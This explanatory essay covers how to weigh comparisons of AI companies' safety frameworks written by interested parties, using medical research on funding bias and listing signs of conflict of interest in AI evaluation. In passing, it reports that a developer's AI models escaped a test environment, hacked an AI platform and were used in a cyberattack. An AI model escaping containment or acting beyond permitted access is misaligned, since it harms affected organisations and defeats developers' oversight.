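# Judging comparisons of AI safety frameworks written by interested parties

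## What is compared, and who makes the comparisons

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called AI safety frameworks, on how they will keep those models from causing severe harm. Comparisons of these frameworks, or of the tests and staff rules that go with them, report how they differ or which is strongest. Regulators, investors, journalists and business customers can all use such comparisons, since few of them will read a dozen long policies and even fewer can test a model themselves. But most of the people who write comparisons have a stake in the result. They include AI companies, the companies' trade body, their critics, the firms they pay for testing, and researchers promoting their own standards. Readers who rejected everything written by interested parties would have very little left, so they need to judge how much of it to believe.

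### Frameworks, test suites and single policies

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its AI models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had published frameworks when Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed them for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They say a complete framework covers how the company finds risks, measures them against a level it is willing to tolerate, and reduces them, as well as who decides and who checks. The central part is an if-then rule. The company names a *threshold*, a measurable sign of danger such as a score on a test of hacking skill, and pairs it with a *mitigation*, a protection that must be in place once a model crosses the threshold,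 such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its files. If the company cannot get the protection to work, the framework should commit it to pausing development or release.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, follows this pattern. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes its four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI commits to placing each new model in a tier from one to three in every category, and each tier has its own mitigations. But OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, under which it rated its GPT-6 Astra model "critical", the top level, for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, a watchdog group, the older document has no assessment for loss of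 control. Anyone rating "OpenAI's framework" therefore has to decide which document to rate, and the choice will affect the rating.

Frameworks also specify who may decide that a model is safe enough to go ahead. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk-management standards in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* and found quite different arrangements. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final call on some measures together with the chief executive, and shared plans with the board and a separate trust. OpenAI gave the work to an internal Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a board committee.

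An *evaluation suite* is a set of tests, with rules for running and scoring them, used to measure a model's capabilities or safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives a biological example. Experts identify a bottleneck, a capability that somebody would need to make a biological weapon. Test writers then ask the model questions about laboratory protocols to see whether it has that capability. The suite also includes the exact wording of the prompts, the marking scheme and the settings that control how random the answers are. Each of these can change the score, so two companies that both report a biology score may have measured different things. The forum concedes that the lack of common technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare.

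Some comparisons cover a single type of company policy. Whistleblowing is a good example because companies can easily match each other's headline commitments but not the details. OpenAI has a "raising concerns" policy, and Microsoft and Anthropic have their own reporting channels. A comparer might ask who may report, to whom, whether they can do so anonymously, and what happens next. California now requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the person who reported, and quarterly reports to officers and directors. The law's specific protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, although other staff keep their general rights under state labour law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed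 who qualifies. A table that records only whether each company has an anonymous channel would omit these details.

### The legal weight of a framework

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, which many of the companies made around the time of an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They are now part of legal duties in California and the European Union, which makes any comparison of them more consequential.

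California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, which the law defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Only the Attorney General can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

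The company largely decides the content. It must describe its approach to ten matters, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessors and internal governance, but no clause sets the thresholds themselves. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune*. The company must then follow the rules it chose, so comparing its documents with each other can lead to an accusation. In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year, and Forlini found no risk tiers in the documentation of any major model OpenAI had released since May. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. What counts as a violation was still legally unclear when Stelling and colleagues wrote.

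The first item on the Act's list requires a company to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Somebody has to establish what the consensus is, and published comparisons are a natural place to look. If a comparison presents current industry habit as best practice, it could lower the standard for every company.

The law's future is unsettled. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws with similar elements enacted in New York and Illinois. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, and the heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair-competition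 and nuisance statutes.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties, and companies may show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice that covers safety frameworks. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

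Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must meet content requirements that go further than California's. One measure requires a company to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Another requires it to describe that allocation in its framework, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. A rater who marks a signatory down for unclear responsibilities therefore comes close to judging whether it complies with the Code.

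The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models only since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers. By late November the Commission had pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same newsletter summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and say they want the EU to build the capacity to check them. Until it does, outside comparisons will probably do some of the checking.

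### The comparers and what they stand to gain

An author's interest can be financial, such as sales, fees, grants or a later job. It can also be reputational, and reputation matters as much to an institute that wants its ratings quoted as to a company hiring researchers. An interest in access is easier to overlook. Developers largely decide who may test a model before release, so an evaluator who depends on their permission has reason to stay on good terms with them, even without being paid. Authors can also have an ideological interest, which they seldom declare, in the form of a prior commitment about how dangerous AI is or how far governments should control it.

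Developers have the most obvious stake, because a good result helps them sell, recruit and reassure regulators. Their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, is funded by its member companies, so it shares this stake indirectly. Its report on outside testing describes its members' own practice. The Forum's view is that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones, and that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths they judge most useful. That position suits companies that would like to control when outsiders look, but it also has real arguments behind it, since internal teams know their systems best and few outside organisations can do the work securely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), whose principles fed into SB 53, instead emphasises the need for robust mechanisms to check industry's safety claims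 independently.

Commercial testers depend on fees, often from the companies whose models they test. The forum's report describes developers hiring outsiders to add capacity in busy periods or to design tests in specialised fields. A tester who hopes for another contract has a motive to be lenient with the client. The tester also has a motive to be strict, because a tester known for leniency is of little use to a developer that wants to convince sceptics.

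Non-profit raters and campaign groups may lean the other way. A finding that companies fall short attracts more attention, and perhaps more donations, than a finding that all is well, and some staff will have chosen the work because they already thought the risks were grave. The Future of Life Institute's rating work is hard to separate from its campaigning. It rates companies in its AI Safety Index, publishes Uuk's newsletter on the EU law, and runs a website with the text of the Code and a statement from the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter. The Midas Project calls itself a watchdog, and its job is to find breaches.

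Governments are not neutral by default, since a regulator wants its own regime to look effective, and a government institute that tests models may need the developers' cooperation for access to them. The British government's AI Safety Institute has published an analysis that describes what frameworks contain without scoring them, and a reader can take it largely at face value. By contrast, California's complaint in its lawsuit is one side's case, pleaded "on information and belief" by a party seeking penalties. That matters when reading its dismissal of OpenAI's statements about the July attack as "self-serving", though they may well be.

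Some authors propose a standard and then measure others by it. Siméon Campos of SaferAI led a 2025 proposal for how AI companies should manage risk. He also co-wrote the SaferAI assessment, which turns that proposal into 65 weighted criteria and scores the twelve frameworks against them. A company that organised its policy differently will lose marks, whether or not its plan is worse. Stelling and colleagues defend the standard as an adaptation of established practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. They publish a quotation and their reasoning for every score, so sceptics can check the scoring, but the choice of standard is harder to check this way.

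The field is also small. Campos co-wrote the *Safety Frameworks and Standards* memo too, with staff of the Standards Council of Canada and other standards organisations. The memo concludes that frameworks would benefit from the rigour of international standards, a conclusion its authors' employers would welcome. But Ziosi and colleagues also criticise those standards as often abstract, slow to change and not designed for frontier AI. That criticism deserves some extra credit because it goes against their own side.

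### Conflict of interest and error

A *conflict of interest* is a circumstance that could sway an author's judgement, but its presence doesn't show that it did. Mätzler, for example, founded Prighter, a firm that represents AI providers in dealings with the EU regulator. Mätzler's article lists appointing a representative among the things the AI Office expects providers to have done. This advice is good for Prighter's business, but it also matches what the AI Act requires of providers based outside the EU, so readers who dismissed it because of who gave it would be worse informed.

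Outsiders often cannot tell whether an interest influenced a report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with thirteen authors, offers guidance on putting SB 53 into practice. Its notes disclose that one author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since moved to Anthropic and that Dean Ball, a member of its advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. Another author now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports under the Act. All three finished their work on the report before they moved. The prospect of a job might have led them to soften the report, or it might not have existed while they were working on it, and readers cannot tell which from the notes. Readers can, however, examine the report's advice. It recommends a stronger system of outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government, both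 of which would mean more scrutiny for Anthropic and OpenAI.

It is also not always clear which position a party's interests favor. OpenAI opposed SB 53. In August 2026, after its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anyone who inferred OpenAI's position from its commercial interest alone would have been wrong on one of the two occasions.

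### Systematic review and risk of bias

Motives are mostly hidden, so it makes sense to examine method, and medicine has the most developed way of doing so. In a *systematic review*, the reviewers decide in advance on their question, how they will search, which studies they will include and how they will appraise them, and they report all of it. Without these steps, even an honest reviewer can end up with the studies that agree with what they already thought. For each study, the reviewers judge the *risk of bias*, the chance that its design, conduct or reporting pushed the result in one direction. For a comparison of safety frameworks, that means asking whether the authors chose their criteria before or after reading the documents, whether two people scored each document separately, and whether they dropped any company or criterion. An author's stake is a reason to check these points more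 closely, but the judgement rests on what the author did. Reviewers then state how certain they are of the conclusion, given all the evidence. For a claim such as "company A's whistleblowing policy protects more staff than company B's", they might be highly certain about the written rules but very uncertain about what happens to an employee who uses them.

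## How an author's interest changes a comparison: evidence from medicine

Drug companies test their products against competitors' and publish the results, hoping doctors and regulators will act on them. AI companies and their critics do something similar when they compare safety frameworks. Medicine has thousands of trials that measure similar outcomes and often name their funder, so researchers can count how often the funder's product wins. Far too few comparisons of AI safety frameworks have been published for such a count, so the medical studies are probably the best guide to how, and how much, an author's interest changes a comparison.

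### Opposite verdicts on the same drugs

By the early 2000s, several companies were selling newer antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia and paying for trials against each other's products. Different trials of the same two drugs reached contradictory conclusions. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined whether funding contributed to these contradictions. They found 42 reports of randomised trials that directly compared two of these drugs. Drug companies had at least partly funded 33 of them, and the main analysis included 30 of those.

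Heres and colleagues wanted each trial judged by people who did not know who had paid for it. They replaced the drug names in each abstract with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", masked the doses, and gave the abstracts to a psychiatrist and an internist. Each physician separately scored every abstract from 1 to 6 according to which drug it favoured. The scale had no neutral score, so an abstract that showed the drugs to be about equal scored 3 if the comparator had minor advantages and 4 if the sponsor's drug did. Some of the wins may therefore have been slight.

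The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts, compared with about 15 expected if sponsorship had made no difference. It appeared to Heres and colleagues that "whichever company sponsors the trial produces the better antipsychotic drug". The two physicians always agreed on which drug an abstract favoured, but only moderately on its exact score. Peer review did not seem to help, since the sponsor's drug won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed reports. Where rival manufacturers had each paid for trials of the same pair of drugs, the favoured drug tended to change with the sponsor.

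These contradictions are stronger evidence of the sponsor's influence than the 90% figure. A company that keeps winning might have the better drug, but two companies cannot each have a drug that is better overall than the other's. Both could still be reporting accurately if each tested its drug on the patients or the outcome for which it works better, but a doctor who saw only one company's trials would be misled.

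### How the sponsor's drug could win

Two of the authors then read the full reports, this time knowing who the sponsors were, and looked for features that could have helped the sponsor's drug.

The most obvious problem was the dose of the rival drug. Several studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses cause more movement problems without more benefit. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 milligrams, while competitors consistently used higher doses, up to 12 in some trials. Some trials set the dose of olanzapine too low, capping it at 15 milligrams when the most effective dose is 20. Short trials could also favor olanzapine, which may reach its full effect sooner because doctors don't have to raise its dose in steps, as they do with risperidone and clozapine.

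The choice of patients could also favour one side. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several of its rivals entered trials against it. Some patients in those trials may already have tried it without success, which would have put risperidone at a disadvantage. The reports seldom stated whether the trial had excluded such patients. A sponsor can also choose an outcome on which it expects its drug to do better. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial on weight gain that compares a drug known to cause little with one known to cause a lot.

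Some of the statistical choices made favorable results easier to get. Some trials aimed only to show that the sponsor's drug was not worse than its rival by more than a set margin. In two of them, the margin was so wide that a drug could pass with just over 60% of the rival's effect. In one study of mental performance, a research group corrected for the number of statistical tests it had run, but it did not do so in a comparable study. Without that correction, a team that runs enough tests will find some positive results by luck.

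Authors could also leave things out. They often described favourable results in detail but mentioned unfavourable ones in a single sentence at the end of the results section, or left them out entirely. Some reports lacked information on very likely side effects, such as weight gain with olanzapine. There are two common ways to handle patients who drop out of a trial, and some authors may have presented whichever one gave a significant difference.

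Abstracts had similar problems on a smaller scale. One abstract reported in detail that the sponsor's drug caused significantly fewer movement problems. It also listed the side effects on which the drug did worse, but not whether those differences were significant. Some teams presented the same trial in several conference posters with different first authors, which could make it look like several independent studies.

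Heres and colleagues called their analysis speculative and did not claim that these features caused the wins. They said that only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could test its effect. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not accuse the sponsors of trying to mislead. The two authors who searched for problems knew which drug each sponsor made, so they may have been quicker to see features that fitted their suspicion. The sponsored trials also had strengths, including regular audits and careful data management. The nine trials without company funding had between nine and 113 patients in each group, and some were too small to detect a difference. Organisers could easily adopt one of the suggested remedies, which is to ask the rival manufacturer before a trial starts what dose of its drug they should use.

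### Design or publication

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Oostrom came closer to finding the cause by collecting double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, many of which tested the same drugs against each other under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

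Across all the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without the manufacturer. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, on a base of 0.35. It was larger when Oostrom looked only at trials with industry funding. That makes sense if companies bias results toward their own drugs and universities, which have no product to sell, don't.

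The design features that Oostrom could measure explained little of this. Trials comparing the same two drugs were similar in dose, length, size, and the age, sex and initial illness of the patients, whoever funded them, and adjusting for these features hardly changed the result. This is evidence against the dose explanation, at least as a general one. But Oostrom could adjust only for features in the data, and trial reports tend to leave out some of the problems that Heres and colleagues suspected, such as including patients whom the rival drug had already failed to help.

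Most of the difference arose because trials were more likely to be published if the manufacturer's own drug had done well in them. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register their trials in advance, though other norms about openness were changing at the same time, so registration may not fully explain the change. When some trials go unpublished, a reader could check every published one, find nothing wrong, and still have a misleading picture.

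### Sponsored studies across medicine

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of health care. It extends well beyond psychiatry, covering 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have results that favoured the sponsor's product and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions.

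A *risk ratio* is one proportion divided by another. "Risk" here just means the chance of something happening, good or bad. In this case:

risk ratio = (share of sponsored studies that were favourable) ÷ (share of other studies that were favourable)

A risk ratio of 1 means that sponsored and independent studies favour a product equally often. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies will do so, and a ratio of 1.34 implies 67. Even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, 50 of those 64 studies would have favoured the product without it. The average ratio cannot apply in every case. If 80 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would imply that more than 100 out of 100 sponsored studies did.

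The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 1.17 to 1.37 for results and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for either estimate. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless rated the evidence on results as only moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. For harms, they had just four papers and an interval of 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

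They also checked whether the sponsored studies had weaker methods. Sponsored and other studies did not clearly differ on most of the standard risk-of-bias items, including how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they lost track of any. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. So a reader who used the usual checklist would not have found the problem. However, the conclusions agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98).

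*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues, 2003) had found a similar mismatch. Trials with for-profit funding were much more likely than trials with non-profit funding to recommend the new drug as the treatment of choice (odds ratio 5.3, confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4), and neither the size of the drug's effect nor its side effects seemed to account for the difference.

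An *odds ratio* compares odds, the number of favourable studies for each unfavourable one. When favourable studies are common, it makes a difference look much larger than a risk ratio does. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* reports an odds ratio of 2.8 for industry funding across head-to-head trials in medicine. An odds ratio of about that size would arise if, for example, 76% of independent trials and 90% of sponsored trials were favourable, but the risk ratio would be only about 1.2. The paper also reports that, of 57 industry-funded trials designed to show that a treatment was equivalent to another or no worse, 55 succeeded. Companies may have run those trials only when they were fairly sure of the answer, but wide margins for what counted as equivalent or no worse would produce the same result.

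### Reviews by authors with a stake

A trial produces new data, whereas review authors select and interpret data that others produced. Most comparisons of AI safety frameworks are closer to reviews, because the raters work from existing documents.

*Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) collected ten studies that had compared reviews with and without financial conflicts of interest. Reviews with a conflict were about twice as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (risk ratio 1.98, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11, 411 reviews). Those reviews also tended to have weaker methods, unlike the sponsored trials that Lundh and colleagues had examined.

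The numerical results of the reviews showed no clear difference. Jørgensen and colleagues (2006) matched industry-supported reviews with Cochrane reviews of the same drugs, which removes many other possible explanations. Across 14 such reviews, the average estimates of how well the drugs worked were similar. Yank and colleagues (2007) examined 124 reviews and found that financial ties were associated with favourable conclusions but not with favourable results. If anything, the reviews with ties had slightly fewer favourable results (a risk ratio of 0.84, from 0.62 to 1.14). Authors with ties seem to have combined the evidence in much the same way as other authors but described it more favourably.

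It would be risky to conclude that an interested reviewer's numbers can be trusted, because Hansen and colleagues had only one study for each of those two findings on results and rated eight of their ten studies at high risk of bias. Still, the practical lesson for readers is to check a review's summary against its tables before relying on it.

*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) examined 31 reviews of whether diet drinks cause weight gain. Makers of artificial sweeteners would benefit from a finding that the drinks do not, while sugar companies and sellers of bottled water would benefit from the opposite finding. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached conclusions favourable to sweeteners, and all four funded by its competitors reached unfavourable ones. Of the 23 reviews without industry funding,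 15 were favourable.

In this small sample, the competitors' reviews differed more from the independent reviews than the sweetener makers' reviews did. This matters for AI because an author who offers a rival standard or campaigns against the companies can look neutral when the companies' interest is more obvious.

The authors' personal ties followed the same pattern. Conclusions were favourable in 18 of the 22 reviews that had an author with ties to the food industry, but in only one of the nine without such an author. (The paper's abstract gives four of nine, which does not match its table or risk ratio.) The four exceptions among the 22 were the reviews that competitors had funded. In 13 of the 31 reviews, authors had ties that the review did not disclose. Mandrioli and colleagues found these ties by searching other papers, public databases and CVs.

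The numbers in this study are small and depend on debatable coding rules. Mandrioli and colleagues counted a review as favourable if it called the evidence inconclusive, reasoning that this amounts to accepting that sweeteners have no effect. They could not agree on how to classify the results of 12 reviews because the reporting was confusing or incomplete. Unlike Hansen and colleagues, they found a difference in results. Three of the four sweetener-funded reviews had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 independent reviews. But the confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 2.34 to 127.29, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Nearly all the reviews had a high risk of bias, regardless of who funded them.

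### Guidelines, opinion pieces and professional interests

Much of what people write about AI safety frameworks is less formal than a systematic review, and medicine has evidence on less formal documents too. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* that authors with financial conflicts more often recommended the drug or device under discussion. The summary of the journal version, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, gives a risk ratio of 1.26 for all the document types together, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.44. For guidelines alone the estimate was also 1.26, but it rested on less evidence, and the interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reasonably treats that result as leaving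 the influence of conflicts uncertain.

Nejstgaard and colleagues could not tell whether non-financial interests affect recommendations. Such interests matter in AI safety, where some authors have built careers on a particular view of the risk. In one suggestive case, *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* found that 63% of conclusions by clinicians were favourable to screening (12 of 19), compared with 32% of those by authors from public health and epidemiology (13 of 40). The clinicians may have had a professional attachment to screening, or may have given more weight to benefits they had seen in their own patients, and the percentages fit either explanation.

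### Confounding, and the case against "funding bias"

Sponsored and independent studies differ in more than who paid for them, a problem known as *confounding*. A company might pay for trials mainly of drugs it already has reason to think will work, while universities also test doubtful ones. The company would then get favorable results more often even if it ran every trial perfectly. Oostrom found that companies do choose more effective drugs to test, and that they also choose weaker drugs to test them against. Of these two choices, only choosing a weaker comparison drug is a way for the company's interest to influence the comparison.

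One way to reduce confounding is to compare only trials that address the same question. A meta-analysis pools the results of similar trials, so researchers can split each one into commercially funded trials and other trials, then compare the two groups. The result is a *ratio of odds ratios*, which is the treatment's odds ratio in the commercial trials divided by its odds ratio in the other trials. A value below 1 means that the commercial trials showed a larger benefit. For instance, if a drug had an odds ratio for relapse of 0.80 in the other trials, a value of 0.90 would mean that its odds ratio in the commercial trials was 0.72.

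Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies of this kind, covering 2,725 trials. The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), which is compatible with no effect. As planned in advance, they also analysed two kinds of study separately. Where the original researchers had asked only whether a company paid, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Where they had asked whether the company was in a position to influence the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), which means that trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated the benefit by about 12% on average.

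This seriously challenges the simple view that money corrupts results. It suggests that funders who only pay may do little harm, and that the trouble comes from those who help with the design, analysis or reporting. Nejstgaard and colleagues say that the finding needs confirmation because it differs from those of earlier studies. Even if it holds, funder involvement is still a concern because it is common. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Industry had funded 68% of them, and 47% had involved industry analysts.

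A larger project should give a firmer answer. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe a database called COMFIT, which has 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses. Their only estimate so far, which they label preliminary, is 0.90 (interval 0.84 to 0.96). It comes from the largest of the 17 studies in the database, which makes up about a fifth of the data. Cochrane Denmark and CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*, from the centre that leads the project, gives 2026 as the expected date for the main publication.

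These estimates are much smaller than Oostrom's, perhaps partly because of how researchers classify the trials. If two rival manufacturers each pay for a trial of the same pair of drugs, both trials count as commercial, and biases in opposite directions could partly cancel out. Oostrom avoided this by recording which drug in each trial belonged to the sponsor. Ratios of odds ratios also measure only the size of the reported effect, not whether authors exaggerate in their conclusions.

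Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, goes further and argues that researchers should abandon the idea of funding bias. Cochrane defines bias as a systematic error in results, and Roig-Loscertales finds no compelling evidence that industry influence produces such an error and no clear mechanism by which it could. A case study in the article supports the more modest point that one cannot assume industry-funded studies produce different results from others. Roig-Loscertales also objects to stigmatising private research for its origin, as though that were "a form of original sin".

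The claim about mechanism looks weak after Oostrom's work, because selective publication is a clear mechanism. But reviewers already call that problem publication bias, and they check for it whoever the funder is. Roig-Loscertales may therefore be right that funding need not be listed as a separate bias. An interest would then explain why familiar errors happen more often and in a particular direction. Mandrioli and colleagues conclude the opposite, because standard checks did not explain the pattern they found, and they support including funding among the things reviewers formally assess. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether a reviewer may mark a study down solely because of who paid for it.

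### What survives the objections

The best-supported finding is that authors with an interest in a product write more favourable conclusions about it. This pattern appears in trials and in reviews, including matched reviews with similar numerical results, so the product's quality is unlikely to explain it. The evidence that interests change the numerical results is weaker. It is strongest where a funder controls the study or can prevent an unwelcome result from being published.

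Both of those conditions often apply to AI comparisons. A developer that compares its own model with a rival's usually designs the test, runs it, writes it up and decides whether to publish. A campaign group usually does the same with its scorecard. An AI comparison is therefore more like a drug trial that the funder heavily influenced than one where the funder only provided the money. AI has also had nothing as well established as the registers that show which drug trials took place, so outsiders would find it hard to count unpublished comparisons.

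The table lists the ways an author's interest can enter a comparison and gives a likely counterpart for each in AI. The counterparts are analogies, which the medical studies did not measure. The analogy is loosest for weights, because the closest match in a drug trial is the margin for calling two drugs equivalent.

| Route | In medical studies | Strength of the medical evidence | Counterpart in AI comparisons (analogy) |
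|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of criteria | The sponsor picks patients or outcomes that suit its drug | Suspected by Heres and colleagues; hard to test | An author picks criteria that its own framework or standard already meets |
| The rival and its version | The sponsor picks a weak competitor, or gives a strong one at a poor dose | Oostrom found weaker competitors, but no sign that dose explained the gap | An author rates a rival's outdated policy, or tests its model with poor settings |
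| Weights and pass marks | The sponsor sets a wide margin for "no worse than" | Suspected; 55 of 57 such industry-funded trials succeeded | An author gives the most weight to its own side's strengths, or sets the pass mark after seeing the scores |
| Omitted results | The sponsor leaves a trial unpublished, or the authors leave out side effects | Strong for unpublished psychiatric trials | An author drops a test, company or criterion that gave an unwelcome result |
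| Wording | Authors write conclusions that are more favourable than their results | The most consistent finding, in trials and reviews | An author writes "industry-leading" in the summary when the scores are close or mixed |
| Repeated publication | A team presents one trial as if it were several | A few examples in Heres and colleagues | Several reports cite the same assessment as if each had confirmed it separately |

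## Signs of a conflict of interest in AI comparisons

Readers can rarely tell from a comparison alone whether its author chose the criteria or wording to suit one side. They can much more easily find out whether the author had a reason to do so. Most of the relevant facts are public but scattered. A funding note may be on the last page of a report, and an author's previous jobs may be listed on a personal website. However, the terms on which a company let someone test its model may be in a confidential contract.

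### Seven signs and where to find them

In this table, "author" includes the organisation the author works for.

| Sign | What to look for | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fees, grants, donations or free computing credits from a rated company, its rivals or its critics | Funding notes, acknowledgements, annual reports, donor lists |
| Equity | Shares or options in a rated company that the author or a close relative owns | Conflict-of-interest statements and the organisation's published policy; often there is no other public source |
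| Employment history | A recent job at a rated company, or a move to one soon after publication | CVs, personal websites, notes in later versions of the report |
| Dependence on access | Whether the author needs the developer's permission to do similar work again | The methods section, the evaluator's account of its terms, the company's documentation for the model |
| Control over publication | A company's right to review, change, delay or block the report | The methods section and the evaluator's policy on working with companies |
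| Authorship of the criteria | A standard that the author or a colleague wrote, or a criterion that rewards support for the author's own projects | The reference list and the full list of criteria, often in an appendix |
| Help to a rated company | Advice on the policy under comparison, or a hand in drafting it | Footnotes, progress reports, acknowledgements in the company's policy |

Payment matters most when the company can also choose the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluation with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. A reader who finds that a developer paid for an evaluation should also ask who picked the evaluator.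 *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms to stop companies from shopping around, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Some of its authors work for organisations that test or rate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, and would probably gain from a bigger market for audits. But these rules would also restrict auditors, which makes the advice more credible.

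Access can be as valuable as money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says on its website that companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. One way to judge how much such help matters is to ask whether the company could take it away. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, applied this test to African evaluation projects. They counted a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder could not withdraw it at will, but a provider's credits as only partly so. Teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computing, data or funding never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep testing.

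A company's control over publication is harder to detect. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually give outsiders non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can influence the assessment's scope, timing and publication. A developer has good reason to check a report for trade secrets or for details that would help someone build a weapon, but a right to remove such details is much narrower than a right to block the findings. A careful evaluator will state which right the company had.

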